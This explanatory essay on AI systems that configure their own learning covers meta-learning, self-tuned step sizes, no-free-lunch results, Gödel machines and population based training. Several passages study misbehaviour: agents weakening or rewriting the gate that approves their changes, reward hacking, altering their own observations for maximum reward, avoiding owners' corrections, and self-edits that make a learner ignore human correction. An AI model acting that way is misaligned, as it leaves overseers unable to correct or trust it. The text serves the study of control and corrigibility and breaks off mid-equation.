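# Learning systems that configure their own learning: how far they work, and how they can be controlled and tested

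## What it means for a system to configure its own learning

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves at a task through examples or trial and error, instead of following rules written for that task. People normally design the learning procedure: the structure of the model, the measure of error, the formula that turns errors into corrections, and many numbers inside that formula. Research going back to the 1980s tries to let the system make these choices itself. If that worked in general, one system could take on many different goals with little handcrafting, meaning that people would have to make few choices about the learning procedure for each task or domain.

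A model such as a neural network computes its output using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A loss function scores the output, and lower is better. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and how steeply it rises. Gradient descent, the standard method, lowers the loss by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters. The multiplier is called the step size, or learning rate. This subtraction is a simple example of an update rule, the formula or program that turns experience into changes in a model's parameters.

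Repeating that update on one task is the inner loop, the ordinary learning process. An outer loop changes something about how the inner loop learns and evaluates the change by how well the inner loop then performs. Meta-learning means using experience of many tasks to improve the learning procedure in this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the inner loop, which fits parameters to the examples of one task, from the outer loop, which fits the settings of the learning procedure to a set of tasks. If ω denotes those settings and θᵢ(ω) denotes the parameters that learning with ω produces on task i, the outer loop searches for the ω that minimizes the total loss Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ(ω)) on test data from the tasks.

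### A step size that tunes itself

For example, a model might have a single parameter w and a task whose loss is ½w². The gradient is w, and the loss is lowest at w = 0. If w starts at 2 and the step size is 0.1, one step gives w = 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.8, and the loss falls from 2 to 1.62.

The meta-gradient shows how to change a learning procedure so that the learner it produces does better. In *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017) use the chain rule to derive it for the step size. The result is minus the product of two successive gradients, which here is −(1.8 × 2) = −3.6. The minus sign means that a larger step size would have lowered the loss further. The outer loop now takes a gradient step with a "meta-step" of 0.05, which raises the step size to 0.1 + 0.05 × 3.6 = 0.28. One step from w = 2 now gives w = 1.44, with a loss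 of 1.04. The method adds little computation or memory use, since it needs only one extra product and one stored gradient.

The step size tuned on the first task fails when the same learner is given a second task, with loss 5w² and gradient 10w. From w = 2, one step at the tuned size of 0.28 moves w to 2 − 0.28 × 20 = −3.6 and raises the loss from 20 to 64.8. Each further step multiplies the loss by 3.24. The untuned step size of 0.1 would have moved w exactly to zero. On a quadratic loss, the ideal step size is the inverse of the curvature. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses the general matrix form of this fact. The ideal step size is therefore 1 for the first task and 0.1 for the second, so the outer loop moved away from the second task's ideal when it raised the step size towards 1.

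The outer loop can't recover by further tuning, either. On the second task the meta-gradient is +720, and the same meta-step of 0.05 would change the step size to −35.72, which sends w uphill. The meta-step was chosen by hand and happened to suit the first task. Chu and colleagues report similar instability on a toy quadratic problem, where the loss spiked as high as 10³⁰ before the method settled down. They divide the meta-gradient by the squared length of the gradient, which turns 720 into 1.8 and brings the step size down to 0.19. They also add a "null step", which skips any parameter update that fails to lower the loss but still uses the failed attempt to adjust the step size. In the example, w stays at 2, and the next attempt reaches −1.8 with a loss of 16.2, which passes. This check is a small acceptance gate, the rule that decides whether a system keeps a change. It works here because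 the loss is exactly what people want lowered, which is often uncertain with larger changes.

### What a system can configure

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts the changeable parts of an AI agent into model, context, tools and architecture. For questions of control, it is more useful to order these parts by how much people leave to the system.

The first things a system can configure are its numerical settings, such as the step size and how heavily it discounts later rewards. People still supply the formula that uses these numbers, the loss, and the numbers of the outer loop, including the meta-step.

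The next rung is learning the update rule itself. In the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) separates learned optimisers from learned loss functions. A learned optimiser is given the gradient and learns only how to transform it, which limits what it can discover, whereas a learned loss function changes the quantity whose gradient is computed. DiscoRL, a rule for reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for actions) that an outer loop discovered at Google DeepMind, belongs on this rung. According to Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the human work shifts to building the training environments and choosing the form that the learned rule may take. They also note that meta-learning needs far more data than ordinary learning, and that the resulting algorithm may fit its training tasks at the expense of others, which is the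 earlier step-size failure on a larger scale.

A system can also adapt to a new task while it runs, using what is in the input and without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how it can arise in a recurrent network, which carries internal activity from each input to the next. An outer loop trains the weights on a broad range of problems that each require learning. The network can then keep learning through its internal activity while the weights stay frozen, and the algorithm it runs may be very different from the one that trained it. Kirsch's criterion for calling this learning is that predictions improve as the input contains more examples. People supply the range of training problems, the outer loop and the feedback in the input.

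A network normally loses what it learns in this way once the context is gone. The remaining rungs involve self-modification, a change that a system makes to its own code, weights or learning procedure and that lasts beyond the current task. In the mildest case, the system changes its harness, the code around a model that controls its prompts, memory, tools and search. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes some systems that revise their stored instructions and others that rewrite executable code. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits the program of a coding agent, and Hyperagents can also edit the component that proposes the edits. In a typical harness experiment, people still provide a frozen language model, the tasks and the scoring.

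A system configures its learning more deeply when it changes its own training data and weights. As Zhou and colleagues describe SEAL, a language model writes its own training material or update instructions, and further training applies them. The updated model's performance then serves as the reward for writing better material, so the same model learns from the material and learns how to write it. People still choose the tasks and the performance measure, and build the training machinery.

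The last part is the acceptance gate. Zhou and colleagues divide every round of self-improvement into three operations: proposing a candidate, collecting feedback on it, and deciding what to retain. The feedback comes from the evaluator, which consists of the tests and scoring used to judge a version of the system, and the gate uses that feedback to make the decision. Some gates check only that the new code compiles, while others require a higher benchmark score. Some methods, including the memory system A-MEM, store new material with no performance check. A strict gate can reject changes that only help later. Zhou and colleagues imagine an agent whose web searches keep failing. It edits its logging code, sees from the new logs that its dates are in the wrong format, and fixes them a round later. A gate that required an immediate gain in score would have rejected the logging edit and so prevented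 the repair.

A system that can revise the gate that approves its changes can approve anything, so designers tend to keep something outside its control. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one design in which a higher-level component rewrites the strategy of a lower one while an outer anchor stays fixed. It also cites work on evolving evaluators that finds a need for independent reference points.

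None of these rungs by itself amounts to recursive self-improvement, in which each improved version makes the next round of changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) offers a useful test, which is whether a retained change alters how the system produces its next improvement. An agent can get better at programming for many rounds while the mechanism that improves it stays as people wrote it.

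### Origins

The idea is older than the methods that now dominate machine learning. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich applied genetic programming (breeding programs by variation and selection) to genetic programming itself. In Schmidhuber's own account, *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020), one level evolved better ways of evolving programs, a further level evolved better ways of doing that, and so on. In the early 1990s, his paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* presented a thought experiment about a network that could learn to change its own weight-change algorithm. From 1994 he worked on agents whose modifiable program included the instructions for modifying it. These agents ran in a framework with an early form of acceptance gate, which kept self-modifications only if there was statistical evidence that rewards came faster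 afterwards. He also noted that a network must receive its errors and rewards as inputs to get better at exploiting them.

Schmidhuber would not count tuning numerical settings as true metalearning, a term he reserves for systems that can rewrite their learning algorithm in any computable way. This is a fair distinction between more and less ambitious systems. But even a system that tunes a single number faces the main difficulty, which is that a setting that succeeds on one task can fail on another.

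Almeida and co-workers published the step-size method in 1998, and Baydin and colleagues rediscovered it almost two decades later. *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) states the practical complaint behind automated machine learning, or AutoML: good performance takes so much knowledge and labour that experts end up involved in every part of the process. According to *Automated Machine Learning* (2020), the field went in about ten years from tuning the settings of fixed models to choosing models, assembling whole processing pipelines and designing network architectures, despite much early scepticism.

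Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, turned these ideas into a research programme. He contrasted the "manual" path to general AI, in which researchers discover the building blocks one by one and then find a way to combine them, with an AI-generating algorithm that learns as much as possible by itself. It would have three pillars: meta-learning the architecture, meta-learning the learning algorithm, and generating the learning environments automatically. His first argument is that computer vision has already moved in this direction. Hand-coded systems were replaced by systems that learned on top of hand-designed features, and then, from about 2012, by systems that learned the features as well. His second argument is that Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced human minds.

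The evolutionary argument shows that such a process is possible, but not that anyone has enough computation to run it. Clune himself says that evolution used unfathomable amounts. The historical argument is stronger but incomplete, since the vision systems that learned their own features still used architectures and update rules designed by people. Clune thought his path was somewhat more likely to produce general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

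### Feasible, controllable, assessable

Self-configuration is *feasible* to the extent that a system which sets up its own learning does well on held-out tasks with few human choices. A held-out task is used only for final testing, never for choosing or tuning the system. In the step-size example, the second task was the held-out task, and the system failed it. The count of human choices has to include those in the outer loop. Kirsch asks whether anything is gained if people must now engineer the meta-learner instead, and answers that arguably it is, because the outer procedure can be simple and wasteful as long as what it discovers generalises widely.

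A system is *controllable* if people can set its goal, limit what it does, stop it and undo its changes. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) describe a demanding version of this requirement, which they call "Work on Command". In their example, a factory system must immediately stop assembling one product, take the specification of another, and start making it with mostly familiar equipment while avoiding certain defects. Its goals and prohibitions may change at any moment, and it must respect safety constraints and stay open to audit. They argue that a trained and deployed network cannot do this because its weights are fixed. In-context learning weakens that argument because it lets a network adapt without changing its weights, but the requirement is still a good standard. For undoing changes, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* calls for regression tests,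 isolated versions and rollback, though rollback restores only the system and does not reverse its effects on the world.

A system that configures its own learning is *assessable* if outsiders can measure what changed and whether the change helped. A rising score is not enough, because the system may be reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Even a real gain can be of the wrong kind. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes acting better from teaching better and proposes controls to tell them apart. One keeps the original improver while the rest of the system advances. Another withholds only the knowledge that the improver gained from earlier repairs, which is straightforward when that knowledge is stored in a memory file or in code, but much harder when it is stored in the weights.

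Such comparisons have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues report that in MetaRSI-v1, a revised improver added 7.2 points in its second term, while the unrevised one added 4.9 from the same start and with a matched budget. The resources used to make the revision were counted separately. In AIDE², a research agent that the system had discovered scored about the same as the original human-made improver, at about 0.780 and 0.782 over three runs each. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude from the literature that systems do retain useful changes and in limited settings get better at making them, but that nobody has yet established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

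The evidence on all three properties comes in very different kinds. Theorems establish what a self-configuring system can guarantee, but only under their assumptions. Controlled experiments on update rules, networks that adapt as they run, and agents that rewrite their code can show that a particular change caused a particular gain. Benchmarks give different AI agents the same improvement problem and the same budget, which makes the agents comparable but also gives them a fixed target to exploit. Laboratory reports cover the most capable systems, but outsiders usually cannot repeat the work. Researchers' judgements fill some of the gaps. Recorded failures prove that a problem can occur but are little help in estimating how often it does. Tests of safeguards bear most directly on control, to the extent that the test conditions resemble those in which people will have to rely on the safeguards.

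## What theory allows and forbids

### No free lunch

Averaged over all possible problems, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better than any other. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. People often cite them as evidence that someone must choose a learner for each kind of problem, and so as an objection to building one system that sets up its own learning on many different tasks.

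The smallest useful case has three points, A, B and C, and a function that answers yes or no at each. There are eight such functions: YYY, YYN, YNY, YNN, NYY, NYN, NNY and NNN. A learner sees the answers at A and B and must guess the answer at C. If it always guesses the same answer as at B, it is right for YYY, YNN, NYY and NNN, which is four of the eight functions. If it always guesses the opposite, it is right for the other four. No rule can do better, because any pair of answers at A and B leaves exactly two possible functions, and they differ at C. If the learner sees only the answer at A, four functions remain. Any pair of guesses for B and C is then right at both points for one function, at one point for two functions and at neither point for one, which again averages 50%.

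Predicting one step at a time doesn't make any rule better than another across all possible histories. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one.

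In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a short general proof that if all functions are equally likely, every label of an unseen point remains equally likely whatever the training data. With |Y| possible labels, every learner therefore has an expected error of (|Y| − 1)/|Y| on such points. The objection is weak because treating all functions as equally likely assumes that past examples carry no information about new ones. Lattimore and Hutter point out that, on this assumption, a green sky would be as likely as a blue one tomorrow even after a thousand years of blue skies.

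The result does not hold in a world whose structure connects what the learner sees with what it must predict. Suppose that constant functions are more common than the rest, so that YYY and NNN have probability 1/4 each and the other six have 1/12 each. The learner that copies B is now right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the perverse learner with probability 1/3. Unequal probabilities are not enough, since yes could be more likely than no at A and B while the value at C still depended only on a fair coin toss.

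Real data do seem to have such structure. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure it by compression. The chance that a string of random bits can be compressed by 20 bits is less than two in a million. Yet for most of the real datasets they tried, they could use trained networks to compress the labels to well below the length that random labels would need. They also turned tables of data, such as flight delays and advertisement clicks, into images with one pixel per feature, and networks built for vision still learned to classify them. These datasets are not a fair sample of all possible problems, because people had found them worth collecting and labelling, but a self-configuring system would mostly be used on problems of that sort too.

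Even in a simple world, a learner needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that always picks the simplest function consistent with its data. In their example, it must learn to label each of the sixteen four-bit strings with that string's first bit. If it sees only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight. Randomly chosen examples would probably have revealed the true rule. This ideal learner also can't be built exactly, because no program can compute simplicity as they define it.

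A weaker form of the objection survives, and it needs no assumption about how likely each problem is. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald state it, every learner that takes only data as input fails on some problem that another such learner would solve. An outer loop does not remove this limit, because a system that tests several learning algorithms and keeps the best is still one fixed rule from data to predictions. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the same point about scientists who choose among their favourite algorithms. According to *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022), some strategies of meta-induction, which means following whichever predictors have done best so far, may dominate other prediction methods. But a strategy that copies other predictors still fails if all the available ones fail.

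### Learning a bias from many tasks

If a general learner must match the structure of its world, it could try to discover that structure from many tasks. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) works out how much data this takes. A learner's bias is defined as its hypothesis space, the set of functions it chooses from. A small space needs few examples but may contain no good answer. People normally pick the space by hand, but in Baxter's model the learner picks it from a family of spaces, using a sample of n related tasks drawn independently from one source, the "environment". It picks the space whose best functions fit the n training sets most closely on average. Choosing the space is the outer loop, and fitting a function within it is the inner loop.

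With enough training tasks and enough examples of each, a hypothesis space that does well on those tasks will very probably contain good solutions to new tasks from the same environment. The number of examples needed per task falls roughly as a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a learner would need per task if it already had the right bias, and b is the number of extra examples needed to find that bias, which are split across the tasks.

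For a neural network that computes k features using W weights, with a simple output layer for each task, a is about k and b is about W. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants and the dependence on accuracy, one task alone needs about 10,010 examples, a hundred tasks need about 110 each, and ten thousand tasks need about 11 each. The total still rises, from about 10,010 examples for one task to about 110,000 for ten thousand. The guarantee for new tasks also requires on the order of W training tasks, so training on a hundred tasks reduces the examples needed for each but is not enough for the guarantee to cover a new task.

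Baxter mentions an experiment in which a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters worked unchanged on 2,600 new ones. This is the kind of reuse the theorem describes, and the tasks here were clearly related.

People still have to choose the family of spaces, which Baxter calls the "hyper-bias". A family that contains only the space of all functions leaves nothing to learn, and a family in which every space lacks good answers makes success impossible. Baxter argues that choosing a family is often far easier than choosing a space, because a designer can assume that useful features exist without knowing what they are. This resembles Kirsch's defence of meta-learning as a whole, and it seems right. But the theorem guarantees only average performance across tasks. If the best functions in the chosen space have an average error of 5%, up to a quarter of tasks could still have an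 error of 20% or more. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the best space in a reasonable time.

*Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task* (Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks that share a linear map from d measurements to k features, with a separate linear yes/no rule for each task. In the worst case, sharing brings no benefit with k tasks or fewer. With t tasks, where t is larger than k, the number of examples needed per task scales roughly as k + dk/t, the same form as in Baxter's result.

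They also found that a learner can discover the shared map from only k + 2 examples per task, far too few to learn any single task well. With k + 1 examples, a linear rule can normally fit any labels, so the data can't rule out any candidate map. With one more example, some maps can produce errors, and the learner picks the map that produces the fewest. This assumes that a single map suits every task perfectly. The number of tasks needed can grow exponentially with k, and each new task still needs many more examples of its own.

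In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) study guarantees for one target task rather than for the average across tasks, in the favorable case where all tasks share the same best classifier. A method that knew how each task related to the target could learn faster with every task added. Without that knowledge, and unless the labels contain little noise, no method can guarantee a better learning rate from more tasks while the number of examples per task stays fixed. Ranking the tasks by closeness to the target is enough to come near the best possible rate. A system that configures itself from experience therefore needs some way to judge which past tasks resemble the present one. The self-tuned step size failed because it had no way to do this and carried a setting from a shallow loss to a steep one.

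### Rewriting only on proof

Baxter's learner can choose only from the family of spaces that people gave it. In *Gödel Machines* (first published in 2003), Schmidhuber proposed a machine without this limit. The machine may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The machine starts with two programs that share its running time. One is an ordinary problem solver, which acts in the environment and collects rewards. The other searches for proofs. People supply a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, the rules of logic and probability, and whatever people know about the environment. Because the axioms include the machine's own program, the proof searcher can derive theorems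 about the machine itself, including how long the search takes.

The searcher runs through programs that write proofs, and each can produce a candidate rewrite. The machine makes a rewrite as soon as it proves that doing so now has higher expected utility than keeping its current software and continuing to search. This test is hard to pass because continuing to search includes the chance of finding something better. Suppose the machine has 100 days left and earns 8 units of reward a day. A rewrite that raises this to 10 but deletes the proof searcher would earn a total of 1,000. If five more days of search would turn up a rewrite that earns 12 a day, waiting would earn 5 × 8 + 95 × 12 = 1,180, so the first rewrite fails the test even though it improves on the current software.

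Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost directly. Under this theorem, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes the test is globally optimal, in the sense that carrying it out has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that is rich enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a program to list leaves some true statements that can't be proved from them, and Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. The axioms can also be consistent but wrong about the world. If one of them overstates a sensor's reliability, the machine could produce a valid proof in favour of a harmful rewrite.

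In practice, the larger problem is the time needed to find proofs. Schmidhuber's search allots time to each proof-writing program in proportion to a prior probability, which in a simple version halves with each extra bit of program length. If some program would find the proof in f steps, the whole search needs at most a constant multiple of f steps. For a 100-bit program, that constant is about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. It is also unclear how anyone would write axioms that imply that a new update rule will help a network learn from real photographs. Among later systems that borrow the Gödel machine's name, the Darwin Gödel Machine replaces proof with benchmark scores, and Statistical Gödel Machines replace it with statistical evidence.

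A machine faces another difficulty when it has to approve a successor that reasons as it does. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, concerns formal systems that can describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can prove P. A system that could prove that conditional for every P would therefore prove every P, including the false ones. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true.

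*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies Löb's theorem to self-modification. Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same system. The agent can't foresee each of the successor's actions, so it has to argue generally that the successor will act only on a proof of safety in T, and that whatever T proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the second claim for a given action only if T already proves that the action is safe, which is the work the agent hoped to leave to its successor. The agent may be able to trust a successor that uses a weaker system than T, but then each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before.

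A Gödel machine meets this obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later approve. Replacing a sorting routine with a faster one avoids the problem, because the machine can prove that the outputs stay the same without assessing its successor's reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered some partial ways round the obstacle. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that an agent can also trust its successors too easily. Each version may put off an important task because it has proved that a later version will do it, so the task never gets done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that uses probabilities instead of certainty. It assigns them to mathematical statements and comes to trust its own later probabilities without contradiction, but its guarantees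 hold only in the long run and it is far too slow to use. Löb's theorem rules out one kind of certainty about successors, but engineers can still get good evidence about them by testing.

### Which agents keep their goals

The Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function, but only if the change is worthwhile according to the current one. This suggests that its goal would usually survive. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In their model, an action affects the world and can also change the agent's future policy or utility function. They compared three kinds of agent that value the future differently.

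Suppose a delivery robot's utility is the number of parcels it delivers each day, and it expects to deliver 8. It could rewrite its utility to equal 10 every day whatever happens, and would then have no reason to deliver anything.

- A "hedonistic" agent values the future with the utility function that it will have by then. It compares 10 with 8 and makes the change.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its current function but overlooks that the rewrite will alter its behaviour. It expects 8 either way and may make the change by accident.
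- A "realistic" agent uses its current function and predicts what its future self would do. It compares 0 parcels with 8 and declines.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent's later behaviour remains optimal according to its original utility function. The proof assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to how it has rewritten itself.

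*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) had already studied a case in which the world does respond. Its agents resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones, but the environment can read their code. In the "Simpleton Gambit", an agent is offered lasting success by its own standard if it turns itself into a simpleton that always takes the same action. A reward-seeking agent that believes the offer accepts, whereas an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code refuses. Accepting serves the reward seeker's goal, but leaves it unable to pursue that goal if the rewards stop.

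A stable utility function does not protect the information that goes into it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) considers agents that can alter their own observations. A reward-seeking agent with this ability has reason to show itself the maximum reward.

Stability is desirable only if the goal is right. Suppose the robot's owners notice that it damages parcels by hurrying, and want it to count only those that arrive intact. It would then work more carefully and deliver 6 a day. That is 2 fewer deliveries a day as measured by its current function, so a realistic agent has a reason to avoid the correction if doing so would lose fewer deliveries than accepting it. The theorem covers only changes that an agent makes to itself, so it doesn't prove that the agent would resist its owners. But an agent that judges the future by its current function would judge its owners' changes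 the same way as its own.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines removing this incentive by compensating an agent so that it is indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. It then has no reason to stop them from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to make sure that the button works on the successors it builds. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) relies instead on the agent being unsure what people want, so that it can treat their attempt to switch it off as information about their wishes. This works only while the agent remains uncertain and regards people as a good guide to those wishes.

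Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a system could become hard to correct without any motive to resist. Their minimal example is a learner that updates on both task rewards and human corrections, and can edit its own update rule. Over time, its edits shrink the weight on corrections towards zero while the weight on rewards stays high. The learner still looks competent and its updates still run, but corrections barely change it. They call a system "teachable" if it can still absorb new human information after any permitted series of self-edits.

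The argument has some empirical support, since deep networks can lose their ability to learn from new experience during long training. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that self-modifying systems would cause this loss in themselves. One mechanism they suggest is excess flexibility, where a learner whose capacity far exceeds the number of corrections people can give it can fit each correction as an isolated exception and leave its general behaviour unchanged.

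### A limit on capacity

The same three researchers had earlier examined what growing flexibility does to learning itself. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide what a system can change into five axes:

- algorithmic: its update rules and schedules;
- representational: the functions it can express;
- architectural: how information flows between its parts;
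- substrate: the machine and memory on which it runs;
- metacognitive: the rule by which it selects and approves changes, including the acceptance gate.

They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Their main example is a learner that answers yes where a polynomial in one variable is positive and no elsewhere. A straight line can label two points in all four ways, but it crosses zero at most once, so it can't produce yes, no, yes on three. Quadratics can label three points in all eight ways and have a VC dimension of 3. In general, polynomials of degree d have a VC dimension of d + 1. The no-free-lunch problem reappears here in a new form, because a learner that may use any quadratic can fit the answers at two points perfectly with either answer at the third.

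The learner in the example raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this increases its utility on the data it has. Each class of polynomials contains the previous one, so the best available fit to the training data never gets worse. If the utility function keeps rewarding higher degrees, the learner will keep raising the degree without limit, yet with ten training points a polynomial of degree 9 can already fit any labels, including random ones. The learner can also switch optimiser, for instance from gradient descent to a second-order method, which changes how it searches a class but not the class's capacity.

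A system's own rule for accepting changes determines which classes of functions it could reach. According to the boundary theorem, the system can still learn, with a guarantee that holds for every data distribution, if and only if the union of these classes has a finite VC dimension. If that dimension is at most K, then with m examples the measured and true errors differ by at most about √(K/m) for all functions in the union at once. If it is infinite, then for any number of examples there is a distribution on which the learner fails. Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately is not enough, because a system that can move freely among single-function classes, each with a VC dimension of zero, can reach every function.

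Wang and colleagues propose the Two-Gate rule to keep a system on the safe side of the boundary. The rule accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The capacity gate requires the new class to lie within a reference class that people fix in advance and whose VC dimension is at most K. The validation gate requires the new version to beat the old one on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ. The term ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error for any function in the reference class, and τ is the minimum true gain that people require.

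For example, let ε be 2 percentage points and τ be 1, and let the old version have a measured error of 30%. The new version then needs a measured error of 25% or less. In the worst case, its true error is 27% and the old version's is 28%, which is still a gain of 1 point. Since every accepted change lowers the true error by at least 1 point, the changes must eventually stop. A system with a true error of 30%, in a reference class where the best possible error is 10%, can accept at most 20 of them. The same validation data can be used for all the proposals, because ε covers the whole reference class.

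This safety requires a lot of data. For n validation examples and a failure probability δ, ε is proportional to √((K + log(1/δ))/n). If the constant is 1 and δ is 5%, an ε of 2 percentage points requires about 32,500 examples when K is 10 and 2.5 million when K is 1,000. Large neural networks have VC dimensions in the millions or more, so the gate would reject nearly every change to such a network unless designers could find a much smaller reference class. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often perform far better than these worst-case bounds imply.

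A validation set can be used to choose among a very large number of models if those models are fixed before anyone looks at the validation results. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples, its true error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error with more than 99% probability. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. A self-modifying system may not meet the condition, because it can use its validation results to invent new models.

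The boundary theorem concerns guarantees, so a system that crosses the boundary might still do well on the data it meets, for the same reason that real learners can do well despite the no-free-lunch theorem. Wang and colleagues need stronger assumptions to show that self-improvement would destroy learnability. They assume that the utility function rewards capacity directly and that the system can always find an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit. Their main theorems also assume independent examples from one unchanging distribution, an assumption that an agent gathering its own data will usually violate. The theorems consider one axis at a time, so a system that changes several at once needs a limit on everything the combined changes can reach.

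The other axes matter mainly because they change which functions the system can reach, although moving to a machine with a fixed, finite memory can destroy learnability even when the VC dimension is 1. A separate result for the algorithmic axis limits the expected gap between training error and true error by limiting the sum of the step sizes. The proof requires a step-size schedule that stays the same when one training example is replaced. A step size that the system tunes using gradients from the training examples doesn't meet this condition, so the result doesn't cover it.

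The Two-Gate guarantee holds only while the gate stays intact, and an agent pursuing higher utility may have a reason to weaken the gate. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the problem of keeping the gate intact. Requiring a new gate to preserve the limit leads back to Löb's obstacle if that gate approves changes based on proofs, but not if it calculates capacity directly. A ceiling on capacity also doesn't help a learner that has stopped responding to correction, because that learner has too little flexibility of the relevant kind. Wang and colleagues therefore propose in their 2026 paper that self-modifying systems also have a floor on learnability.

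## Experiments with learned update rules and self-tuned settings

### Tuning settings during training

Researchers can't determine from theorems how well a system will configure itself on the tasks people care about, so they run experiments. In the simplest experiments, a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts its own numerical settings, such as the step size, the weight on a bonus for trying varied actions, and the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Good values differ between tasks and often change during a run. People usually look for them by training many agents with different settings and keeping the best.

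Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, merged this search with the training itself. In one version of their method, a population of agents trains in parallel, and each agent repeats four steps:

1. It trains by gradient descent for one to ten million steps.
2. It averages its score over the last ten episodes.
3. If it ranks in the bottom 20% of the population, it copies the weights and settings of a random agent from the top 20%.
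4. After copying, it multiplies each setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random.

A toy problem shows why copying helps. Two workers try to maximise 1.2 − (a² + b²), starting from a = b = 0.9, but one can only improve a and the other only b. Alone, each ends at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker worker copies the stronger one every four steps and slightly changes its direction of search, they reach the maximum of 1.2, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

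On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation and memory tasks, a population of 40 agents reached 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for a random search with the same number of agents. When Jaderberg and colleagues used the population's final settings from the start of training, performance was worse, so the benefit came partly from changing the settings over time. In a translation task, the method produced a step-size schedule similar to one that people had reached by extensive tuning.

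Population based training favours whatever raises the score soon. For example, cutting the step size early can bring a quick gain but slow later learning. According to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021), this can leave the final networks worse than those trained with a good hand-tuned schedule. A strict acceptance gate also favours short-term gains over later learning.

### The gradient through an agent's updates

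Meta-gradients replace copying and random changes with calculus. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write θ for the agent's parameters and η for the settings it may tune. The agent first updates its parameters on some experience τ:

θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η)

It then tests θ′ on later experience with a loss J′, whose own settings stay fixed. The settings affect J′ only through θ′, so the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

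dJ′/dη = (∂J′/∂θ′) × (dθ′/dη)

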